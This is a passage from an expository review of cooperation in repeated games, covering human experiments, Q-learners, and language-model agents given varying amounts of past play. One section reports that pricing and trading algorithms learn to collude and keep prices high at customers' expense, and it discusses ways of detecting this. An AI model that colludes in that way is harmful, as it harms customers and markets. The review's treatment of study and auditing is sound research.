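People in that experiment chose how much history to use. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled how much history students saw. They divided 368 students into groups of eight, who played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In each round, the computer paired the students anonymously within their group. A student met the same person about 21 times on average but could not recognise them. Depending on the session, the screen showed what the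 two had done in their last one to four meetings, or showed no history.

Cooperation started at about 50% in every session. It fell to about 10% when students saw no history, but eventually rose above 50% in all the other sessions. Over the second half of the experiment, cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two past meetings. This was significantly higher than with none or four. The evidence that two is better than one or three is weaker, because Ma and colleagues report no significant difference from either.

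A longer record appears to have two opposing effects. Students who saw a longer run of mutual cooperation were less likely to break it. In Ma and colleagues' model, the chance of breaking it is about 30% with one remembered meeting, 9% with two and under 1% with four. But a longer record also includes older defections, and students who saw only mutual defection returned to cooperation more readily when the record covered a single meeting. The model reproduces the peak in cooperation at two remembered meetings, though its two parameters were chosen to fit the same cooperation rates. The large jump in cooperation from no history to one remembered meeting doesn't depend on the model.

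## What people do when both kinds of strategy are open to them

The plain repeated prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of whether people condition on the state or on history, because its state never changes. Vespa and Wilson therefore had people play their two-state game. Players cooperate only in Low in the game's symmetric state-only equilibrium, but a trigger strategy can also sustain cooperation in High.

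The subjects were students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, 14 of them played 15 games with randomly drawn, anonymous partners. Each version of the game had 42 or 56 subjects. A game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Subjects always played at least five rounds, so that even short games produced several choices, and learned only afterwards which rounds counted for payment.

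### The baseline game

In the state-only equilibrium, nobody cooperates in High, but subjects cooperated there just under 70% of the time in their first five games and a little over 50% in their last five. In Low, they cooperated about 75% of the time.

These averages don't show whether subjects were reacting to their partners. A more direct test uses games in which both players cooperated in Low and the subject then cooperated in High. The next round is also in High whatever the partner did, so a player who looked only at the state would act the same whether the partner had cooperated or defected. Subjects were about 42 percentage points more likely to cooperate again if the partner had cooperated. The gap was larger in the later experiment in which Vespa and Wilson varied the transition rule. With the smaller temptation to defect in High, 96% of subjects cooperated again after their partner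 cooperated, and 24% did after their partner defected.

To estimate how many subjects used each strategy, Vespa and Wilson used a statistical method from Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). They listed ten candidate strategies and worked out what each would have chosen in every round, given what the partner actually did. The method assumes that each subject follows one strategy but departs from it by mistake with the same probability in every round. It then finds the error rate and strategy shares that make the observed choices most likely.

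Suppose a subject cooperates in Low, cooperates in High while the partner defects, defects in High along with the partner, and cooperates once the game is back in Low. A trigger strategy that reverts to the state-only equilibrium predicts all four choices. The state-only equilibrium strategy gets the second choice wrong, and tit-for-tat gets the fourth wrong. The estimated error rate in the baseline is about 17%, so each wrong prediction makes a strategy about five times less likely relative to one that predicts the choice correctly.

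In the last five games of the baseline, about 21% of choice sequences fit the state-only equilibrium, 25% fit tit-for-tat, 31% fit trigger strategies and 12% fit unconditional cooperation. The last three are cooperative strategies and together make up 68%. Any two players using them would cooperate and stay in the High state. Almost nobody used a state-only strategy, such as always defecting, that would have earned less than the equilibrium one.

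The individual shares are rough estimates, and the one for the state-only equilibrium has a standard error of 13 points. When Vespa and Wilson added strategies that start by cooperating in High and then take turns, one of them received 23% and the trigger that reverts to the state-only equilibrium fell from 21% to zero. Both of those strategies depend on history, and the state-only share stayed at 21%. Some of the apparent unconditional cooperators may also have been trigger players whose partners never defected. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the estimation method's results with strategies that subjects had stated themselves, and found that the method recovered them fairly well.

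### When people stop using history

Vespa and Wilson then changed one feature of the game at a time. The next table gives the estimated shares for the last five games. The cooperative strategies are again tit-for-tat, the two triggers and unconditional cooperation.

| Version | State-only equilibrium strategies | Cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21% | 68% |
| Smaller temptation in High | 6% | 78% |
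| Any defection in High leads to Low | 6% | 91% |
| Small random changes to payoffs | 14% | 75% |
| Chance moves the state | 58% | 26% |
| State fixed at Low | 31% | 63% |
| State fixed at High | 56% | 22% |
| No effect on partner's current payoff, defecting in High pays 190 | 36% | 32% |
| No effect on partner's current payoff, defecting in High pays 280 | 70% | 25% |

Cutting the temptation payoff in High from 280 to 250 cents gave joint cooperation the highest total payoff, so players no longer had a reason to consider taking turns. State-only play became rare. It was just as rare under a stricter rule, where a single defection sent the game from High back to Low. The stricter rule raised the share of cooperative strategies more than any other change, and the most common strategy became a trigger with a threat of permanent defection, which is credible under that rule.

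Having more states to keep track of did not make people more likely to ignore history and respond only to the current state. Experimenters tested this by showing both players a small random number in each round that made cooperating slightly more or less attractive. This raised the number of states from two to 22 and the number of state-only strategies that don't randomise from four to about 4.2 million.

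Play fit the state-only equilibrium more often when players lost control of the state. Vespa and Wilson let chance move the game from Low to High with probability 0.6 and back with probability 0.2. The only state-only equilibrium is then to defect in both states, and 58% of choice sequences fit it. Trigger strategies can still sustain cooperation in Low, but not joint cooperation in High, so some of these subjects gave up cooperation in Low that they could have sustained by conditioning on history.

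When the game stayed in High throughout, subjects cooperated only slightly more than 20% of the time, compared with over 50% in High in the baseline, even though each round had the same payoffs. So the prospect of falling back to Low did much to sustain cooperation in the baseline. Hilbe and colleagues' simulated populations also cooperated most when defection damaged the environment.

### Bad experiences in another state

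In the later experiment, Vespa and Wilson made defection in High more tempting and cooperation there riskier. The table shows how often subjects cooperated in the last five games, across both states.

| What determines the state | Smaller temptation | Larger temptation |
|---|---|---|
| The players' actions | 63% | 61% |
| A coin toss each round | 56% | 38% |
| Fixed for the whole game | 60% | 35% |

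With the larger temptation in High, triggers can sustain full cooperation only if the players' actions move the state. Cooperation fell sharply only in the two versions where actions don't move it. But cooperation also fell in Low, even though triggers could still sustain it there. When the state is fixed, a game in Low is the same whatever the temptation in High. In the first game, subjects cooperated in Low at least as often with the larger temptation in High as with the smaller one. By the last five games, both players cooperated in the first round of Low games 32% of the time with the larger temptation and 55% with the smaller one. Subjects who had happened to play more of their earlier games in High cooperated less in Low.

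These subjects were reacting to their experience with earlier partners, which gave them no information about what their current partner had done. Setting the state by coin toss each round had a similar effect within a single game. With the larger temptation, among pairs that cooperated in the first round, 43% of those in Low in the fifth round were still cooperating, compared with 79% when the state was fixed at Low. Defections in High seem to have reduced cooperation in Low. A strategy that cooperates in Low and overlooks defections in High would have avoided this, but it requires partners to agree on which defections to overlook.

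### Why removing the effect on partners matters

In the last two versions of the original experiment, a player's payoff in a round depended only on the state and their own action, so defecting affected the partner only by changing the state. In the Low state, players earned 100 for cooperating and 125 for defecting. In the High state, they earned 130 for cooperating and 190 or 280 for defecting, depending on the version.

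With these payoffs, players gain little by conditioning on history. In the state-only equilibrium, they cooperate in Low and defect in High, and average 138.6 if defecting in High pays 190 or 177.1 if it pays 280. Two players who cooperate in every round average only 122.5. To do better than the state-only equilibrium, they have to take turns in High, with one cooperating to preserve the state while the other defects. If defecting pays 190, the player who cooperates first averages about 142, only three cents more than in the state-only equilibrium, and about a quarter of the estimated strategies took turns in this way. If defecting pays 280, the player who cooperates first averages about 171, which is less than in the state-only equilibrium. Only 5% of the estimated strategies took turns in that case, and 65% matched the state-only equilibrium.

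Punishment is also weaker in these versions. A player who defects in retaliation takes nothing from the offender in that round. The player can hurt the offender only by letting the state fall, which hurts both of them. Vespa and Wilson caution that their design cannot separate this effect from the lack of a better arrangement that treats both players alike. They mention an experiment by Vespa on a shared resource where such an arrangement existed, and the most common behaviour still moved towards a state-only equilibrium. But that resource could grow without limit, so the number of states may also have played a part.

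### Predicting when state-only play appears

Vespa and Wilson used these results to construct an index, the minimum probability a player must assign to its partner using a trigger strategy for using one itself to be better than playing the state-only equilibrium. The index extends the confidence measure from the running example, which was 27% for two players who might each use a grim trigger.

In the baseline, both strategies cooperate in the first round and don't differ until the game reaches High. The table shows a player's discounted average from that point on, in cents.

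| Player's strategy | Partner uses the trigger | Partner plays the state-only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 200 | 146.1 |
| State-only equilibrium | 183.6 | 151.4 |

The trigger earns 16.4 more against another trigger and 5.3 less against a state-only player, or about 5.36 before rounding. If p is the probability that the partner uses the trigger, the two strategies do equally well when

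16.4p = 5.36(1 − p),

so p is about 0.25. A player who thinks that more than one partner in four uses the trigger should use it too.

The index falls to 0.18 with the smaller temptation and rises to about 0.74 when the state changes by chance. It is 1 in both versions where a player's choice doesn't affect the partner's current payoff, because no equilibrium that treats the players alike does better than the state-only one. State-only play was generally more common where the index was higher.

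The stricter transition rule is an exception. It raises the index to 0.37, because a player who cooperates alone in High now also loses the better state, yet state-only play almost disappeared. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (Vespa and Wilson, 2015), an earlier version of the work, suggests that the index compared the wrong strategies. If the choice is between a trigger that threatens permanent defection and defecting from the start, the required probability is only 0.07. This may well be the right comparison, but Vespa and Wilson chose it after seeing the results. They also developed the index from the experiments it fits, so it still needs a test on new games.

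### One state, two states and many

Subjects in the baseline behaved much like people in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, who mostly play always-defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. In the two-state game, the counterparts of these strategies are the state-only equilibrium, a trigger strategy that reverts to that equilibrium, and tit-for-tat. Together, these three account for about two-thirds of the estimates.

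Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from many prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that people are more likely to cooperate when an equilibrium can support cooperation. In their 2011 experiment, cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience when no equilibrium could support it. But *Facing the Grim Truth*, a paper on people who play against robots, notes that many subjects always defect even when grim trigger could be an equilibrium.

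State-only strategies seem to describe behaviour better in experiments with many states. Vespa and Wilson cite work by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey on public investment, by Vespa on a shared resource, and by Salz and Vespa on firms that enter and leave a market. Some of this evidence is indirect, because it shows that behaviour changes with the rules of the game as a state-only equilibrium predicts, but not that individuals ignore the past. In Vespa's experiment, though, state-only strategies could account for most subjects' choices.

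The experiment with 22 states suggests that the number of states does not matter, at least when the extra states come from temporary random changes. The 2015 paper also reports a game with four states that the players' actions could reach. State-only strategies were about as common there as in the baseline, at roughly 35% including unconditional cooperation and defection, but only about 80% of subjects began by cooperating, compared with 95% in the baseline.

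They also recovered less often from a bad start. When only one player cooperated in the first round, both cooperated in the second round in 12% of games, compared with 55% in the baseline. Both defected in 46% of games, compared with none in the baseline. Vespa and Wilson suggest that having more possible futures makes people less sure of their partners, and that failed attempts at cooperation then produce play that resembles a state-only equilibrium. On this account, some players in large games who seemed to respond only to the state had tried to use history and failed.

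### What students can tell us about software

The 2015 paper argues that if undergraduates with anonymous partners quickly learn to use history, people outside the laboratory probably do too, because they interact for longer and have more ways to coordinate. The argument is weaker for software agents. The students could see what their partner had done, and many expected cooperation from the start. In the later experiment, when students' actions moved the state, 76% cooperated in the first round of their first game. A program that sees only the current state cannot use a trigger strategy, and one that learns from scratch does not start out expecting cooperation.

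The experiments may be a guide to the rules people would write for an agent. In their 2019 paper, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects to design strategies that would play in their place, and found that asking for strategies had a negligible effect on how subjects behaved. Most subjects chose always-defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that win-stay, lose-shift was not common, so people who design agents may also overlook it, even where it would sustain cooperation.

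Students relied on memory to carry bad experiences from one game to another, so this effect is less likely in an agent that starts each game afresh, though a program that keeps learning across games could show it. A designer can calculate the index for either kind of agent from the payoffs and the discount factor, but must still find out what the agents will expect of each other.

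## What reinforcement learners come to do, and who bears the cost

Most people who enter a repeated game know that a partner may retaliate if they defect, but a program that learns by trial and error has to discover this. It must reach cooperation by chance, then learn that defecting undermines it, and its partner must learn the same at about the same time. The two Q-learners in Lu and colleagues' experiment could not observe past play, and they never helped each other until they could trade tokens. Learners that can observe past play sometimes do better, but they often settle on strategies that people rarely use.

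### What a learner can find out

A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally tries one at random. After each round, it updates a single entry, the one for the state s it was in and the action a it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [(1 − δ) × points this round + δ × highest Q in the next state].

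The learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate. The factor 1 − δ keeps the values on the scale of a single round.

"State" here means whatever the learner observes. A learner that observes nothing of the past has one state and two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Once it stops learning, it takes the same action every round. A learner that observes the last round's actions has four states and eight values, so it can learn tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift or any other memory-one rule that doesn't randomise.

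Suppose each kind of learner faces a tit-for-tat partner in the running example with δ = 0.8. The learner with memory eventually learns that, after a cooperative round, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 26.6, so it cooperates. The learner without memory defects once, gets 37 and raises its value for defecting. The partner retaliates one round later. If the learner has gone back to cooperating by then, it gets 0 and lowers its value for cooperating, even though its earlier defection caused the retaliation.

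*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) shows how much this mistake can lower a learner's payoff. A learner without memory faces a partner that is either friendly or hostile. A friendly partner turns hostile with probability 0.01 if the learner cooperates and 0.05 if it defects. A hostile partner turns friendly with probability 0.05, but only if the learner cooperates. Cooperating earns the learner 2 when the partner is friendly and −0.5 when it is hostile, while defecting always earns 1. Always cooperating would earn about 1.58 on average. Starting from a hostile partner, the learner averaged between 0.88 and 1.05 for every combination of learning rate and exploration that Compte tried, about what it would earn by always defecting.

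### Q-learners and people in the same games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares people with pairs of Q-learners that could see past play in the same prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual cooperation paid each player R, mutual defection paid 25, and a lone defector got 50 while its partner got 12. In the main version, each learner saw the last round's actions. The learners made fewer random moves as training went on. Training ended when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then switched learning off and recorded another 1,000 rounds. They trained 1,000 new pairs for each combination of R and δ. The human data came from 240 new participants and several earlier experiments.

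The table shows how often each group cooperated. The learners in the last column randomly tried each entry in their own tables about fifty times as often as those in the main version.

| δ | R | People | Q-learners | Q-learners, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
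| 0.90 | 48 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

At δ = 0.5, people cooperated between 8% and 45% of the time, while the learners almost never did. In the main version, the learners cooperated less than people in all twelve games, although four of the differences were not statistically significant. Being able to use history was clearly not enough to make the learners cooperate. With R = 40, grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ is at least (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.4, yet at δ = 0.75 almost every pair of learners ended in permanent defection.

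More exploration helped only where cooperation was very profitable. It made win-stay, lose-shift the most common strategy in the games with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9. This strategy deters defection if δ is at least (50 − R)/(R − 25), which is 0.67 for R = 40 and 0.09 for R = 48. For R = 32 the threshold is 2.6, which is impossible to meet because δ can't exceed 1. Kasberger and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, because a defector there gains 18 points at once and loses only 7 in the next round. In that game, 92% of the learners that explored a lot ended up always defecting.

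With R = 48 and less exploration, the most common strategy was a previously undocumented one that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. It cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round, so two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Either could gain by defecting when the other cooperates, since both will defect in the next round either way. The learners seem to fall into this pattern because a long run of mutual defection lowers the value they assign to defecting after mutual defection. If both then switch to cooperation at about the same time, each gets 48, which reinforces the switch. The share of learners using the strategy rose from 56% at δ = 0.9 to 64% at δ = 0.95, which is why cooperation fell slightly as δ increased.

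People used neither of these strategies. In the four games with high R and high δ, 83% to 95% of their estimated strategies were versions of tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The learners almost never found grim trigger when training with a single partner. When Kasberger and colleagues shuffled ten learners between partners, as experimenters do with people, grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy and win-shift, lose-shift disappeared. But cooperation then stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R of at least 40.

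Longer memory had mixed effects. At δ = 0.95 and R = 40, learners that explored a lot cooperated 85% of the time with one round of memory, 97% with two and 91% with three. Among those that explored little, the rate fell from 55% with one round to 45% with two and 41% with three, perhaps because the larger tables leave more to learn.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that, under broad conditions, Q-learners that train against themselves learn win-stay, lose-shift instead of permanent defection. Kasberger and colleagues note that the result depends partly on the values the learners start with.

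### Cooperation without punishment

Two learners can also cooperate when neither would punish a defection. Take two learners without memory in the running example, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.8. Each values cooperating at 30 and defecting at 20, so both cooperate. One of them tries defecting and gets 37, which raises its value for defecting to

0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 30) = 21.7.

The learner's value for defecting is still below 30, so it goes back to cooperating. Its partner, which got 0, lowers its value for cooperating from 30 to 29.1 and keeps cooperating too. If the partner always cooperates, the learner has to try defecting 13 times before it values defecting more than cooperating. If it stops exploring before then, both cooperate forever, but only because neither has learned that it could gain 7 points a round by defecting.

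Discovery is especially likely to be slow when δ is high. With δ = 0.95, the same learner needs 21 experiments, because the immediate gain makes up a smaller part of each update. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) concludes that learners without memory reach the Nash equilibrium in a class of price-competition games if they explore enough. However, the time they take grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives a formula for what such learners do as their exploration dies out, provided they have first tried their options enough. They may end up cooperating or defecting, depending on the learning rate and the payoffs.

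Learners that never stop exploring can cooperate by a different mechanism. Compte simulates two of them in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 2.5 and its victim −0.5. While a learner's best value lies between 1 and 2, mutual cooperation raises its value for cooperating and mutual defection lowers its value for defecting, so both outcomes make cooperation look better. One-sided defection makes cooperation look worse to both players. The learners therefore go through disorganised spells of defection until both happen to favour cooperation again. Neither learner has a rule for dealing with a defector, although an observer might take the pattern for a quarrel and a reconciliation.

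If a disorganised spell lasts too long, the values fall to about 1 and mutual defection no longer makes cooperation look better. To escape, both learners must try cooperation in the same round, usually more than once. If a tenth of each learner's moves are random and half of those are cooperative, both cooperate by chance in one round in 400. Compte started learners in this state and ran them for 10,000 rounds. None escaped with a learning rate (α) of 0.1, 20% did with α = 0.3, and 92% did with α = 0.5. But fast learners also abandon cooperation quickly, and even with α = 0.5 both cooperated only about 16% of the time.

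A reinforcement learner that doesn't receive past actions as input still behaves in a way that depends on history while it is learning, because its value estimates summarise past payoffs. It becomes a state-only player only when learning stops.

Researchers can test whether cooperation is backed by punishment by forcing a single defection and watching what follows. The next table shows what two identical players do after one of them breaks its own rule and defects once during steady cooperation.

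| Rule used by both | Next round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (no memory, learning off) | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Only the injured player defects | They take turns defecting |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Both defect | Both defect |

Kasberger and colleagues used a version of this test. After training, they let each pair play 50 rounds, made one learner depart from its strategy in three of those rounds, and estimated the other's strategy from its responses. For learners with one round of memory, the estimates were close to the strategies the researchers read directly from the tables.

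The forced defection has to be brief if the learners are still learning. In the example above, a partner without memory would keep cooperating after one defection but stop after 14 in a row, once its value for cooperating had dropped below 20. After a long series of defections, this slow adjustment would look like punishment.

### Partners that never stop adapting

In Kasberger and colleagues' main design, the learners trained together from the start. A deployed agent will also meet partners whose learning methods are unknown to it. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether any learner can be guaranteed to do as well as the best fixed action would have done, whoever its partner is.

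In the first example, Alice has an unforgiving partner, Bob. She has two actions, and gets 2 if Bob matches hers, 0 if he chooses the other one, and 1 if he chooses a safe third option. Bob expects one of her two actions and matches it until she tries the other, then plays safe forever. Alice doesn't know which action he expects, so she may choose wrongly in the first round and permanently lose half her payoff. The best she can do is pick at random, for an average of 1.5 instead of 2.

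An agent can stop cooperating for good without any plan to punish its partner. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) analyses a Q-learner that never explores. The learner tolerates some defection, but after a long enough run of defections it starts to defect too and cannot return to cooperation.

Loftin and Oliehoek's main result is more surprising, because it holds even if Bob forgives everything. Whatever Alice did before, she eventually gets the same average payoff if she commits to a given action from now on. They consider a game with N actions in which Alice gets 1 if Bob matches her and 0 otherwise, and they construct a different Bob for each kind of learner:

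- If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he matches her only on the action she was least likely to settle on. She could get 1 by using it, but she usually gets 1/N.
- If Alice never stops switching, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each choice and begins to match her only after that. She nearly always leaves too early, so she again gets about 1/N.

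With ten actions, the first kind of learner loses at least about 0.8 of the 1 point per round it could have earned, and the second loses at least about 0.9. A learner that decides at random which kind to be still loses at least about 0.32 against a suitably chosen Bob.

These are worst cases, in which Bob knows exactly how Alice learns. If her learning is not guaranteed to settle, there may be no computer program that can carry out Bob's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some learner can succeed against every partner that a computer could run. The worst cases also don't require Bob to gain anything from his behaviour. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only where it expects to benefit, but they leave designing learners with guarantees under that assumption to future work.

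The problem also appears in milder form with ordinary partners. Under fictitious play, a well-known learning rule, a player chooses the best reply to the average of all the other player's past actions. If Alice has used one action for 1,000 rounds, a partner using this rule will not follow her to another until she has used the new one for more than 1,000 rounds. Methods with performance guarantees exist for partners that respond only to Alice's last few actions. An agent trying to get other learners to cooperate with it therefore has a reason to keep its memory short and respond quickly, so that they can see the consequences of their actions.

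### Allowing for how the partner learns

The owner of a learner can also take the partner's learning into account. Compte lets each owner add a small bonus to the value its learner assigns to cooperating, and looks for bonuses that neither owner would want to change. In the simulation with α = 0.5, two learners without a bonus average 1.16. If one owner adds a bonus of 0.04, the pair escapes from defection more often and stays out longer. The more lenient owner's learner then averages 1.45, and its partner gains even more, averaging 1.56.

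A learner with too large a bonus can be exploited. Against a partner with a bonus of 0.08, a learner without one earns an average of 1.89, and both cooperate only 19% of the time. Compte's payoffs imply that the lenient partner averages about 0.49, less than it would get by always defecting. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* likewise concludes that a Q-learner that keeps exploring will detect a partner that always cooperates and exploit it. Compte still finds pairs of bonuses that are in equilibrium and can produce much more cooperation than ordinary Q-learning. He assumes that owners find them by trying different settings and comparing the results.

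Another approach is to learn a model that predicts how others will respond. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) shows why this can make cooperation harder. In its game, players in a long line each see what the previous player did and decide whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by θ, which is between 0 and 1, and each player receives 1 if the next player cooperates. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance that the next player cooperates by at least θ. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if players always cooperate after cooperation and cooperate with probability 1 − θ after defection.

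Spiegler's players predict the next player's behaviour with a model that balances accuracy against simplicity, as many machine-learning methods do to avoid fitting noise. Suppose θ is 0.5 and players cooperate with probability 0.99 after cooperation and 0.49 after defection. Only 2% of players then follow a defector. A model that makes the same prediction in both cases therefore has an average squared error only 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.0049 higher than one that distinguishes them. If the penalty for a more complex model exceeds this, the learner expects the same response whatever it does, so it defects. Cooperation fails because the threat that sustains it deters defection so well that players seldom carry it out.

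Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the number of situations grows. Spiegler proves that if each case in the model carries a penalty c, players cannot sustain cooperation at m or more values of θ when 2cm³ is greater than 1. With c = 0.001, they can sustain it at seven values at most. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor goal for an agent that has to learn about threats, unless the agent gives extra weight to rare events that would change its best action.

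### When cooperation harms others

So far, cooperation has benefited everyone in the game. But if the players are two shops, cooperating may mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Suppose an item costs the shops 2, and 100 people value it at anything from 0 to 10, evenly spread. At a competitive price of 2, 80 people buy it and gain 320 in total. At 6, the most profitable joint price, 40 people buy it and gain only 80. The customers lose 240, of which 160 goes to the shops as profit. The other 80 goes to no one, because 40 people no longer buy an item they value at more than it costs the shops.

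Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learners can come to collude without being instructed to. Each learner saw both firms' last prices. According to Kasberger and colleagues, the learners often settled on prices above the competitive level, and after one of them cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually recovered. This pattern suggests that the learners punished price cuts and had not merely failed to discover them. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) reran these learners with 15 possible prices, which gives 225 pairs of last prices. Its index of collusion, calculated from the firms' profits, rose from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at 0.95.

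Barring pricing programs from using past prices would prevent punishments that depend on a record of who cut prices, but it would leave other ways to keep prices high. In Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly*, firms take turns setting prices and can keep them high by responding only to the rival's current price, much like the players in the alternating prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Q-learners that took turns and saw only the rival's current price often learned to collude.

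Regulators could go further and stop programs from seeing rivals' prices. Xu and Zhao's results suggest that prices would then eventually fall, but perhaps only after a very long time. Owners could also get around the rule by using Compte's bonuses. In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, Compte finds equilibria in which learners without memory mostly charge more than the competitive price. He warns that outsiders may find the bias from such bonuses hard to detect.

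Changing how programs learn might work better than restricting what they see. Kasberger and colleagues cite Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), who found that prices quickly fell to the competitive level when learners also updated their values for prices they had not charged. In the running example, this kind of update would stop a learner without memory from cooperating out of ignorance, because calculating what the other action would have earned shows in every round that defecting earns between 7 and 17 points more. To make such updates, a firm needs a good estimate of what it would have sold at other prices. If the learner sees past prices, a higher immediate profit no longer settles whether a price cut is worthwhile, because the cut may lead to a state with lower future profits.

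Authorities also need to find collusion that already exists. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* proposes detecting it from the strategies that pricing programs have learned. An auditor draws a point for each pair of last prices and an arrow from each point to the pair that the two programs would choose next. In the prisoner's dilemma, two win-stay, lose-shift players would produce arrows from each one-sided defection to mutual defection, and from there to mutual cooperation. Two players that always cooperate would produce arrows from every point to mutual cooperation. One of the two measures most closely related to the index of collusion is based on how many routes pass through a single point, as they pass through mutual defection with win-stay, lose-shift. Unlike a forced price cut, this method does not disturb the market, but the auditor needs access to both firms' programs.

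However, a search for punishment can miss some of the harm. Dou et al. (2025) study trading algorithms in a financial market and find that they collude in two ways. In some markets, they learn to punish when the price moves too far from its collusive level, as Green and Porter's firms do. In markets with a lot of random trading or very efficient prices, no such punishment can sustain collusion between rational traders, yet the algorithms still collude because their learning is biased. Once a learner undervalues an action, it stops taking that action and so never corrects the estimate. An auditor who forced one of these algorithms to deviate might see no retaliation, so a test for harm to outsiders also has to compare prices or profits with their competitive level.

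## What language-model agents do with a record of past play

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model has already been trained on text about retaliation, but its only information about the game in progress comes from its prompt. Researchers can therefore lengthen, shorten or rewrite an agent's history without retraining it.

### More visible history, less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the history visible to seven open-weight models, each playing against copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum, and the one who claims less gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with the other, who decides whether to share the return.

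In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that each round had a high chance, such as 99%, of being followed by another. They asked the agents to aim for a high long-term total and to write out their reasoning before choosing. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and agents saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent ones. The researchers ran each setting three times.

When the agents saw no past rounds, they could not react to each other, and most seldom cooperated. Six of the seven models paid into the pot no more than about 11% of the time, and none cooperated more than 15% of the time in the trust game. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3% to 82%. Seeing one past round raised every model's rate to at least 99% in that game, but did not always produce cooperation in the others. Gemma 3 12B never paid into the pot when it saw one past round, but did so 74% of the time when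 it saw two.

Longer histories often reversed the gain. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices with two visible rounds and with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50.8 → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
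| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |

Liu and colleagues report that more history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They say cooperation stayed at 95% or above in the other ten, but in one of these, Qwen in the trust game, it dipped to 90% with ten visible rounds. Among the 18, the drop in cooperation between two visible rounds and 80 ranged from 3 percentage points for Mistral in the trust game to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. Cooperation fell by more than half in 11 of them.

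Each setting had only three runs, and the results sometimes differed widely between them. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time on average in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. One run of almost full cooperation and two of almost none would produce these figures.

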